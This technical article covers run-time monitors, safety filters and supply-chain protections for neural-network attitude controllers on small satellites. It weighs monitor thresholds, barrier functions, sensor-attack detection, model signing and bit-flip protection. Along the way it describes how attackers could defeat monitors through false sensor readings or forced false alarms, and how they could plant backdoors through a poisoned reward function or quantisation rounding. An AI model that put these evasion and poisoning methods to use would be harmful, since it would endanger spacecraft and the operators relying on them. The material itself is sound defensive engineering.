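A monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the system reaches a safety limit, while the fallback can still prevent the violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

Suppose that the hypothetical satellite from the earlier example must never spin faster than 5 degrees per second. The monitor checks once a second, and the fallback only brakes the rotation. Full torque adds up to 2.7 degrees per second between checks, so the monitor must take over at any reading above 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 degrees per second. If the gyroscope may read too low, the monitor also has to subtract the largest possible error:

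threshold = limit − (largest change per second × seconds until the fallback acts) − largest sensor error

| Situation | Takeover threshold (degrees per second) |
|---|---|
| Exact reading | 2.3 |
| Reading up to 0.1 too low | 2.2 |
| Reading up to 1 too low | 1.3 |
| Fallback starts one second late | None works |
| Torque capped at 100 rpm per second, exact reading | 4.2 |
| Same cap, fallback starts one second late | 3.4 |

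The last two rows use the torque cap that InnoCube's operators imposed, about 30 per cent of full torque. The cap helps more than a better sensor would because it gives the monitor more time to respond. Without it, a one-second delay makes the guarantee impossible.

### Replacing, forbidding or correcting a command

Basic Simplex switching depends only on the satellite's state. With a threshold of 2.3 degrees per second, it removes the learned controller from a satellite turning at 3 degrees per second, even if the network was about to slow the turn. The threshold also stretches a 120-degree turn to at least 52 seconds, while a satellite allowed to turn at 5 degrees per second throughout could finish in 24.

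Shielding checks each proposed action and blocks it if it is dangerous. If the satellite is spinning at 3 degrees per second, full torque in the direction of the spin could bring it to 5.7, so the shield rejects that action. It allows half torque, which would bring the satellite only to about 4.4. Shields suit controllers that choose from a list of actions, such as a radio agent. A shield could force the agent back to a known frequency at fixed times so that operators can always reach the satellite. Some developers also use shields during training, although a network trained with one may never learn to avoid the forbidden actions itself.

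A control barrier function makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The engineer defines a quantity h that is negative inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≤ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the region, h is strongly negative and may rise quickly. At the edge, it may not rise at all. For the spin limit, h is the spin rate minus 5. With an α of 0.5 per second, a satellite spinning at 3 degrees per second may speed up by 1 degree per second in the next second, so the filter cuts full torque to 37 per cent. At 4.8 degrees per second, it cuts full torque to 4 per cent. It doesn't touch a command to brake.

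### Keeping a camera away from the Sun

A torque changes the spin rate directly but changes the pointing direction only after a delay, so a pointing limit needs a more elaborate barrier. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, simulated a spacecraft that has to turn without its camera entering a cone around a bright object such as the Sun. If θ is the angle between the camera's direction and the Sun, and the cone has a half-angle θF, the constraint is

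κ = cos θ − cos θF < 0

The barrier, which Breeden and Panagou designed, adds a term for how fast the camera is approaching:

h = κ + κ̇|κ̇| / 2μ ≤ 0

Here κ̇ is the rate of change of κ. The added term works like a car's stopping distance, speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, and μ is the deceleration assumed to be available. Every tenth of a second, the filter calculates how high κ and h could rise by the next step. It then picks the torque closest to the network's command from those that keep both slightly below zero.

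Yang and Ben-Larbi ran 10,000 random turns with each setup. They had already trained the network with a penalty for approaching the cone.

| Result | Network alone | With filter, μ = 0.0025 | With filter, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Turns that never settled | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Mean settling time | 27.81 s | 28.47 s | 37.21 s |

With the better setting, the filter removed every violation and lengthened the average turn by only 2.4 per cent. The other setting assumes much weaker braking, so the filter intervenes far too early. When the camera is five degrees from the edge of a cone with a half-angle of 25 degrees, the formula lets it approach at about 1.6 degrees per second with the better setting and 0.3 with the other. A few turns failed to settle with the better setting because the network sometimes brought the satellite to rest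 at the wrong attitude or made it circle around that attitude.

These results come from a nearly ideal case, because the simulation had no disturbances and the filter used the true attitude. If a false gyroscope reading had shifted the estimated attitude by 5 degrees, the camera could have entered the cone by almost that much while the filter calculated that it was still outside. Widening the cone by the largest possible error would prevent this but make detours longer.

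Other researchers have applied run-time assurance to spacecraft that inspect another object. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) covers the filters, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) adds a learned controller for both position and attitude, and *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) uses drones to demonstrate the inspection task. Docking also needs this protection, because the docking network that Arora and colleagues trained had no monitor and still broke some operational limits.

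### LeLaR's Safety Cage

The InnoCube team built a simpler monitor, the Safety Cage, following a European handbook on machine learning in space. They first listed the failures that could endanger the satellite. A malfunctioning controller could spin the satellite faster than 20 degrees per second, which would stress its flexible antenna rods, weaken its radio link and make it harder to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. Wrong magnetorquer commands could also cause such a spin, but over a longer time.

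The Safety Cage ran alongside the controller and received all the attitude control system's data, including raw sensor readings, rotation rates and wheel speeds. Its main limits were:

- 20 degrees per second of rotation about each axis
- wheel speeds of 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the long axis
- a change in wheel speed of 100 rpm per second
- 15 minutes for each experiment, for safety and to save power

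The software clipped commands that would have exceeded the torque or wheel-speed limits. If the satellite exceeded the rotation limit, the Safety Cage would immediately switch the controller off and idle the attitude control system, which would then send no commands to the actuators. After a set time it would also turn off the wheels, and an operator would have to reset the system. Idling was safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling, but a satellite with panels on only one side might not survive it.

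On two axes, the wheel limit alone gave most of the protection because it kept a satellite starting from rest to about 12 degrees per second. The satellite is much easier to turn about its long axis, where a wheel at 700 rpm could bring it to about 24 degrees per second, so the rotation check mattered there. To leave a margin, the team penalised the retrained network for rotating the satellite faster than 10 degrees per second.

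The Safety Cage never had to intervene in the flights that Djebko and colleagues describe, and the monitors on AFRL's later flight had no authority to intervene. So no published satellite flight shows a monitor taking control from a learned controller.

### Finding false readings before they reach the controller

A monitor can also check the inputs, most directly by comparing independent sensors. If two star trackers disagree, the monitor can detect a problem but can't tell which one is wrong. With three, two accurate trackers can outvote one that reports false data. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this rule, assuming noise-free measurements. If an attacker may control any q measurement channels, the monitor can keep its safety guarantee only if the remaining channels would still provide the information it needs after any 2q were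 removed.

A monitor often needs less information than the controller. A spin monitor needs the rotation rate but not the attitude, so false star-tracker data doesn't affect it. In Al-Eryani's example of a mobile phone network, the monitor could tolerate three corrupted channels instead of one when it had to check only the total load. Channels the attacker can't reach help even more. Three of them raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels from two to six. On a satellite, an enclosed gyroscope could be such a channel against an attacker on the ground, but not against a supplier who had tampered with it.

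Another check compares each reading with a model of the satellite's motion. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a study of aircraft-style flight control under sensor attack, relies on the same principle, that genuine readings all come from one physical process and should agree with its dynamics. On the satellite InnoCube, for example, the measured speed of the long-axis wheel jumped by about 185 rpm on 15 December 2025. A real jump of that size would have changed the satellite's rotation by about 6.4 degrees per second, but its attitude was unaffected, so the wheel reading had to be wrong.

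Small errors are harder to find because sensor noise masks them. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a monitor that checks the residuals, the differences between measurements and predictions. Ordinary noise scatters them randomly around zero, while a slow attack tends to push too many to one side or create a pattern. The paper cites a demonstration in which false GPS signals slowly drove a yacht off its route. This test would still miss the constant gyroscope error from the earlier example if the prediction came from the same gyroscope, because the measurement and the prediction would share the error.

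Learned anomaly detectors need no explicit model of the motion. For example, an autoencoder trained on normal observations can raise an alarm when it reconstructs a new one poorly. Shigol and colleagues recommend running such lightweight detectors on board, and suggest comparing the results of the satellite's model with those of a copy on the ground. The comparison can reveal tampering with the model or with data in transit, but if both copies receive the same false sensor reading, they will produce the same wrong command.

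Learned detectors also miss some attacks. Alimohammadi and colleagues, whose work Al-Eryani discusses, detected between 62 and 99 per cent of falsified measurements in a mobile network, depending on how much the attacker had amplified the values. The City St George's detector described earlier was likewise weakest against the smallest changes.

#### A guard on the commands

*ASGARD* presents a guard against attackers who overwrite a drone's commands in memory, an attack that no check on the inputs can reveal. A small neural network between the controller and the motors takes in the command, a summary of the drone's last 80 states and actions, and a prediction of its next state, then outputs a corrected command. During training, a "teacher" version is given information about which command is under attack, and the version that flies learns to imitate the teacher from the drone's motion alone.

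In simulation, drones with this guard completed 95 per cent of missions, with no crashes, when the attacker altered one of four command values. Drones with a plain learned controller completed 40.5 per cent. Those with ARMOR, a controller trained to withstand false sensor data, completed about 50 per cent, so that training gave little protection against altered commands. When the attacker altered all four values, the guarded drones completed 67 per cent of missions, and drones with the other two controllers completed none. The guard also worked fairly well against attacks not included in its training. When it was trained only on attacks on pitch, drones using it completed 77 per cent of missions under attacks on the other three values.

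The study didn't cover false sensor readings, and Salehi and Pattabiraman, who designed the guard, assume that the attacker can't change the guard's software. On a satellite, the guard might repair a torque command that malicious software had altered, but it couldn't help if a compromised wheel didn't respond to the command. Because the guard is a neural network without a safety proof, it also can't serve as the trusted monitor in a Simplex design.

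### How these protections fail

#### The monitor reads the false sensor

In the spin example, a gyroscope that reads 3 degrees per second too low would let the satellite reach 8 degrees per second before the network could no longer add spin. At a reading of 2.3, the monitor would allow another second of full torque, and it would take over at a reading of 5. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) warns that a sensor attack may disable a safety filter in this way without setting off an anomaly detector. The same kind of failure can happen without an attacker. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that hit an obstacle despite a standard barrier filter because its estimate of its own position had drifted.

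Newer filters allow for such errors. Some tighten the barrier condition by a margin. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a filter meant to defend neural controllers against adversarial attack, accounts for uncertainty in the state when calculating which states the system could reach. Both approaches need a bound on the error, and a larger bound makes the monitor intervene more often.

If the attacker controls enough channels, no filter can always tell safe operation from unsafe. Al-Eryani constructs a safe and an unsafe sequence of events that produce the same measurements, so any monitor must either miss the unsafe sequence or interrupt the safe one. More computing power or training data can't help, because the measurements don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two. The safest choice is to consider every state that could have produced the readings and intervene if any of them is too close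 to the limit.

Authentication doesn't solve this either, because a jammer that raises the power on a channel creates a real signal, and the receiver measures it correctly. Every digital signature would be valid, but the monitor would still base its decision on conditions the attacker chose.

If a monitor shares a computer with compromised software, the attacker may be able to alter the monitor. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the decision module and the safety controller on a separate chip. This version also checks whether the main processor's tasks take their usual time, which may reveal an intruder before the physical system misbehaves. InnoCube's Safety Cage was part of the existing attitude control software, and operators could adjust its limits by radio command, so an attacker with command access could have loosened them.

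#### False alarms take the satellite out of service

An attacker can also try to trigger the monitor. In the spin example, a reading 2.4 degrees per second too high makes the monitor replace the network even when the satellite is still. Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who can drive the state to the switching point controls the switch, whichever monitor is in use.

The harm from an alarm depends on how the satellite recovers. The Safety Cage required an operator to reset it, and with one ground station the next contact could be hours away. An attacker who could cause one alarm per pass could keep the learned controller switched off almost permanently. That may do little harm if the conventional controller can carry out the mission, but it would be serious if the satellite idles instead.

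Faults can set off alarms even when there is no attack. If the long-axis wheel had been turning at 550 rpm when its measured speed jumped by 185 rpm, the reading would have exceeded the 700 rpm limit. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If a detector checks once a second, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per check and independent alarms, it has less than a one-in-three chance of getting through a 114-second turn like LeLaR's first without a false alarm. For a 99 per cent chance of getting through 15 minutes without one, the rate must be about one in 90,000 per check.

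Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response by a second. In the spin example, that delay is acceptable only with the lower torque cap. A detector that needs several readings to identify which sensor is wrong delays the response in the same way.

#### The fallback makes things worse

A controller that works well in everyday use may be unsafe as a fallback at the moment of switching. InnoCube's own PD controller, the obvious fallback for LeLaR, would have failed in the spin example. With 120 degrees still to turn, its proportional and damping terms balance only at about 7.6 degrees per second. If the monitor handed over at just above 2.3 degrees per second, the PD controller would keep accelerating the satellite and break the limit of 5 degrees per second within two seconds. It could exceed that limit whenever more than about 44 degrees remained.

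*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers can check the fallback's safety on board during operation instead of proving it in advance. In one case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. But these checks also need to know the aircraft's state, so false readings can undermine them.

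An attacker who controls a sensor may also be able to control an active fallback that uses it. Suppose that a compromised gyroscope always reports 3 degrees per second. A fallback controller that brakes the reported rotation will keep applying torque. With InnoCube's damping gain, it would increase the hypothetical satellite's spin by about 10 degrees per second in ten seconds. The Safety Cage's idle state avoids this because it doesn't use the sensors.

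If the wheels have absorbed momentum from outside disturbances, switching them off passes that momentum into the satellite's body. Djebko and colleagues list this among the critical failures they considered. If the wheels themselves made the satellite spin, however, switching them off slows it down again.

#### The attack stays within the limits

A monitor catches only behavior that breaks its limits. In the spin example, a satellite turning steadily at 2 degrees per second breaks no limit, but it completes a full turn every three minutes and can't keep a camera or antenna pointed at a target. The monitor would also miss the small gyroscope error from the earlier example. A radio agent can choose a permitted channel every time and still lose the link.

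Engineers can add mission-specific limits, such as a maximum pointing error, but the monitor then needs attitude data that the attack doesn't affect. InnoCube's sun sensors and magnetometer together did not give a continuously accurate attitude, but they might have been good enough to reveal an error larger than the 17 degrees the mission could tolerate.

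## Protecting the training data, the model file and its updates

Robust training and formal proofs help only if the satellite runs the network its developers tested. An attacker who tampers with the training or the model file can prepare an attack long before carrying it out. Model poisoning had the highest average score in Shigol and colleagues' assessment. A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger arrives in orbit. The attacker still has to deliver a chosen input, as in an evasion attack, but has already decided how the network will respond to it.

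Some triggers are much easier to deliver than others. If the trigger for an anti-jamming agent is a pattern of received power across several channels, anyone with a suitable transmitter can send it. To set off a backdoor that responds to wheel speeds, an attacker would need a compromised wheel or malicious software on board.

Stealing the model file also makes evasion easier, because it turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) advises developers to guard access to a model as carefully as access to the raw data. It also lists the difficulty of stealing a model as a strength of machine learning, because a model has so many parameters. This offers little protection to a small controller. LeLaR's weights take up only about 44 kB at 32 bits each, and the file that holds them on the satellite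 is 105 kB, smaller than most photographs.

### The simulator and the training data

Most research on poisoning concerns models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A controller trained by DRL gets its examples from a simulator, where an attacker could add one line to the reward function that favours full torque whenever the wheel speeds match a certain pattern. If the pattern came up once in 10,000 steps, a billion-step training run would contain 100,000 examples of it, which might be enough to teach the controller this response without visibly changing the average reward.

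The main control is provenance, a record of where each file came from and who changed it. Developers can also store a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. Shigol and colleagues recommend verifying the source of incoming data, filtering out anomalies and running automatic integrity checks before any retraining. These controls mostly require staff time, since a second person has to review each change to the simulator or the reward. An insider may still get a harmful change past the reviewer.

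Filters can remove some poisoned data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one that drops any training example that lowers the model's accuracy, and others that look for outliers or suspicious clusters. These filters work best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. For LeLaR, they could have screened the sensor measurements behind the noise model, but they could not have found a malicious line in the reward function. A second, independently written simulator would reveal false physics in the first, but developers would have to build and maintain it.

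### Training and the search for backdoors

An attacker can also tamper with the training software. NIST cites an attack that lowers a model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. To guard against this, developers can record the exact software versions, settings and random seeds, and have a second team repeat the training on separate computers. If the weights match, that is good evidence that nobody tampered with only one team's computers. Repeating the training doubles the computation, and parallel training often produces slightly different weights even without an attack. The check also fails if both teams use the same poisoned library.

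Ordinary tests reveal poisoning that ruins a model's general performance, like the learning-rate attack on the New Shepard model, but they probably won't reveal a backdoor. Suppose each of three wheels can spin at any speed from −1,500 to 1,500 rpm, and the trigger is a particular 10 rpm band for each wheel. A random set of speeds matches all three bands on average once in 27 million tries. If a developer simulates 10,000 turns of 60 steps each, and we assume every step is an independent try, the chance of meeting the trigger is only about 2 per cent.

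NIST describes several ways to look for backdoors directly:

- **Reconstructing the trigger.** Software searches for a pattern that reliably makes the model give a particular wrong answer. Most such methods assume that the trigger always occupies the same place in the input.
- **Inspecting the model.** A second model learns to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. One such method has to train thousands of example networks first. If each needed as many steps as LeLaR's second round of training, the total would run to trillions.
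- **Cleaning the model.** Developers prune the network or train it further on clean data. Some backdoors survive when this further training changes only the last few layers.

Most of these defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. NIST also cites a finding that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. For example, a controller that responds sharply to unusual wheel speeds might have a backdoor, or it might have learned that a wheel near its limit needs different treatment.

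For small controllers, the certified bounds described earlier can cover inputs that random tests miss. A developer could try to prove that the network never commands more than 5 per cent of full torque when the attitude and rotation-rate errors are near zero, whatever the wheel speeds. A backdoor that breaks this rule would make the proof fail, so the developer would not need to guess the trigger. The calculation might be slow for a network with 39 inputs, and it would miss a backdoor that acts only during a turn unless the developer also wrote a rule for turns.

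### Converting the network for the flight processor

Developers often shrink a network before loading it onto a satellite, for example by removing weights or by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. If the converter rounds weights between −1 and 1 to 8-bit numbers, each weight changes by up to 0.004. In a neuron with 64 inputs of size 1, these errors typically add up to about 0.02 but could reach 0.25 if they all had the same sign. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could therefore look for weights that let the network pass every test at full precision but make it misbehave after conversion. A compromised conversion program could do the same damage more directly.

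The remedy is to test the converted network as thoroughly as the original. ECSS recommends repeating the evaluation after conversion and again on the flight hardware, and mentions TensorFuzz, a tool for finding inputs on which the two versions give different outputs. This testing takes little time for a network as small as LeLaR's. At 38 milliseconds per decision, the flight processor could run the 600,000 steps in the earlier example in a little over six hours.

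### Signing, uploading and rolling back

After the tests, the developer can sign the converted file. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key to produce a signature. The satellite holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The satellite recomputes the hash and rejects the file if the signature doesn't match.

The signature should also cover the constants that scale each input and the order in which the inputs reach the network. If an attacker halves the scaling constant for the gyroscope, the network will receive a reading of half the true rotation even though no weight has changed. A typical signature takes up less than 100 bytes, and checking it should take a small processor seconds at most. Protecting the private key takes more effort. Preferably, the key should be kept on a device with no network connection, and using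 it should require two people.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved the file. If the training was poisoned, the satellite will accept the poisoned network.

Operators should also authenticate the commands that upload and activate the file. Otherwise, an attacker could switch the satellite to another signed network at a bad moment. The Space Data Link Security protocol from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), an international standards body, supports authentication. The sender uses a secret key to add a code to each block of data, and a sequence number lets the satellite reject recordings of old commands. Each block becomes slightly longer, and the operator has to manage the keys for the whole mission.

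Shigol and colleagues recommend that model updates be versioned, auditable and reversible. On a satellite that can store several weight files, as InnoCube can, cautious operators would load the new network into a spare slot and have it compute commands for an orbit while the old one stays in control. Running two networks of LeLaR's size would take about 76 milliseconds of each second. After the switch, the satellite would automatically return to the old version unless the operators confirmed the new one within a set time.

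Attackers can also exploit rollback. A signature on an old network remains valid after someone finds a weakness in that network, so an attacker with command access could reinstall it. But if the satellite refused every older version, the operators couldn't undo a bad update. A workable compromise is to keep a signed list of approved versions and remove any that the operators no longer trust. ECSS advises against using one machine-learning model to compensate for the failure of another, so the last resort should be a conventional controller.

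### Weights that change in memory

A signature check at upload does not detect later changes to the weights. The processor usually copies them into working memory and runs the network from there. If a bit in that copy changes, the original file and its signature are still valid, but the network behaves differently.

Radiation can cause such a change when a charged particle strikes a memory cell and flips a stored bit, which engineers call a single-event upset. Shigol and colleagues mention incidents on the satellite Galaxy 15 and the Hubble telescope. They also note that attackers can cause faults deliberately with lasers or voltage glitches, although this usually requires access to the hardware, most realistically before launch.

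The harm depends on which bit flips. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.1 changes it by less than a hundred-millionth, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁷. If that weight connects a neuron to an output, the network will command full torque almost every time the neuron is active. Eight-bit weights limit the damage, because one flip can change a weight by at most about half the range of values it can take.

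ECSS recommends deliberately flipping bits in a model's parameters to test how it responds. The weights in LeLaR's network take up about 354,000 bits, at 32 bits per weight. A developer could simulate a 60-step turn for every possible single-bit flip in about 21 million steps, or 2 per cent of the number in LeLaR's second training run.

#### Error correction and scrubbing

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 per cent more storage and lets the memory correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Scrubbing means reading the whole memory at regular intervals and correcting single errors before a second one occurs in the same group.

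If each bit had, for illustration, a one-in-ten-million chance of flipping per day, LeLaR's weights would pick up an error about every four weeks without correction. With correction but no scrubbing, the chance of two flips in the same group within a year would be roughly 2 per cent. Daily scrubbing would reduce that to about 1 in 19,000. These figures treat the flips as independent, but one particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so designers often spread each group across the chip.

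Keeping three copies of the weights and taking a majority vote is another option. The copies would fill about 133 kB, more than half of the 256 kB available on InnoCube's attitude-control computer.

Error correction does not protect against malicious software that changes the weights through ordinary memory writes, because the memory computes new check bits for the false values. To detect such changes, the satellite can regularly hash the weights in working memory and compare the result with a signed value. If hashing takes 50 clock cycles per byte, a 40 MHz processor needs about 55 milliseconds to check LeLaR's network. Running the check on a separate chip is safer, for the same reason as with the monitors described earlier.

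#### Comparing outputs on the ground

Comparing the satellite's commands with those of a copy of the controller on the ground requires downloading little data. For LeLaR, 39 inputs and three outputs at 4 bytes each make 168 bytes per decision, or about 150 kB for a 15-minute experiment. At an assumed 9,600 bits per second, the download would take about two minutes of a pass. The ground copy has to use the same number format, or harmless rounding differences will look like tampering.

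This comparison detects changed weights only if they affected the commands during the recorded period. It can't reveal a backdoor introduced during training, because the ground copy has the same backdoor. It is also done after the event, so it is more useful against slow damage than against an attack that takes seconds.

### Learning on the ground or in orbit

A frozen model keeps the same weights until operators upload new ones. A model that learns in orbit changes its own weights in response to new data, which could help it adapt to a worn reaction wheel or an unfamiliar jammer. Thummala and colleagues expect onboard learning to become standard in the coming decades, but it weakens several controls.

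| | Frozen model | Model that learns in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to change its behaviour | Training computers, uploads or onboard memory | The same, plus the data it learns from |
| What the developer's signature covers | The weights in use | Only the starting weights |
| Tests before upload | Apply to the weights in use | Become less relevant with each update |
| Ground comparison | Needs only the inputs and outputs | Also needs each new set of weights |
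| Adapting to ageing hardware | Requires an upload | Can happen without contact |

An attacker could exploit onboard learning gradually. A jammer might leave one channel quiet for weeks so that an anti-jamming agent learns to prefer it, then block that channel when the link matters most. The real-world poisoning attacks that NIST describes also relied on models that kept updating. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter.

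Retraining on the ground doesn't remove this risk if the new training data comes from the satellite. NIST describes a similar attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Owners often retrain these detectors on recent operating data because machinery drifts with age. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can make the detector overlook the real attack later. On a satellite, a compromised component could send slightly false readings while operators collect telemetry for an update. Operators can at least inspect that telemetry and test the new network before they sign it. A satellite that learns by itself would need to run a fixed set of tests after each update and restore the old weights if any test failed.

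Thummala and colleagues describe two further dangers of onboard training. Malware could exhaust the satellite's computer or power supply by greatly increasing the number of training passes. A fixed limit on training time would prevent this. In federated learning, several satellites train copies of one model and share their weight changes, so a compromised satellite could pass a backdoor to the others. If 20 satellites average their changes equally, one of them can shift the average by any chosen amount by sending a change 20 times as large. Limiting the size of each contribution makes this harder but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. NIST notes that determined attackers can also design malicious updates that pass filters.

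### Retiring a model

A retired network can still help an attacker if other satellites use the same weights or a closely related version. Operators should remove it from the list of approved versions, delete spare copies and cancel any keys they no longer need. They should keep one copy and the training records in a protected offline archive, because investigators may later have to trace a backdoor to its source. NIST describes a technique for finding the training examples responsible for an attack, which would be impossible without those records. Operators would have to keep the archive secure for years.

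### What current guidance asks for

The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA catalogue includes training-data poisoning. Thummala and colleagues complained in 2024 that it treated poisoning mainly as a way to weaken attack detection, didn't separate training on the ground from training in orbit, and offered only generic countermeasures such as data-integrity checks and backups. The catalogue is still active, so some of these criticisms may be out of date. Aerospace News' *DHS S&T launches Aerospace SPARTA framework* (2026) announced a launch involving the US Department of Homeland Security in June 2026. Peled and colleagues designed their 2026 taxonomy of satellite attacks, which includes adversarial machine learning, to complement SPARTA.

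NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), defines attacks and defences for machine learning in general. Its chapter on poisoning draws mainly on classifiers and detectors, so developers of learned controllers can use its categories but will have to adapt the defences. NIST posted a corrected file in April 2025 and in June listed an error to fix in a future revision.

The ECSS handbook is more specific to space. ECSS's *Active Handbooks* still lists its first issue, from November 2024. The handbook names attitude and orbit control as a possible use of machine learning and briefly discusses proofs for neural networks in a control loop, but it focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, not the reinforcement learning that produced LeLaR. It says developers can consider adversarial testing for each application, but detailed methods are outside its scope.

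The handbook also excludes the most critical class of software, category A. Under the rules it reproduces, a controller whose failure could lose the mission is in category B if nothing can compensate for the failure, and in category C if there is a suitable backup. So the handbook could cover a learned attitude controller. But its failure analysis assumes that training raises no safety issues and treats the finished model as a single unit. An engineer who followed it literally would analyse wrong commands without checking whether someone had altered the simulator.

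The handbook offers guidelines, not binding requirements. A chart from ECSS (2025) lists a separate standard for machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, but being listed doesn't prove that the standard is in force. ESA has run a project to develop methods for testing machine learning in space, which its team sees as a step towards extending the handbook. The project's three test cases cover telemetry faults, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, so none tests a learned controller.

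The 2022 issue of the CCSDS link-security protocol protects commands and data whatever they contain, so it can authenticate the upload of a neural network but doesn't check whether the network is safe. The European Commission's proposed EU Space Act, published in June 2025, would require satellite operators to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a mission. That duty would cover a learned controller as part of the satellite's software, but it is too general to guide engineers in testing for a backdoor.

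Shigol and colleagues advise operators to repeat their risk assessment every year, using new research on attacks, and after any retraining or major change to software or firmware. For an experimental controller, reassessing after changes is probably more important than the yearly review. LeLaR's team flew a retrained network within about two months of the first test, so a yearly review alone could have missed the change. Since FRAME's scores are a poor guide to controllers, a useful reassessment would also repeat the attack simulations, backdoor checks and hardware tests on the new version. For a small network, most of these tests can run automatically.
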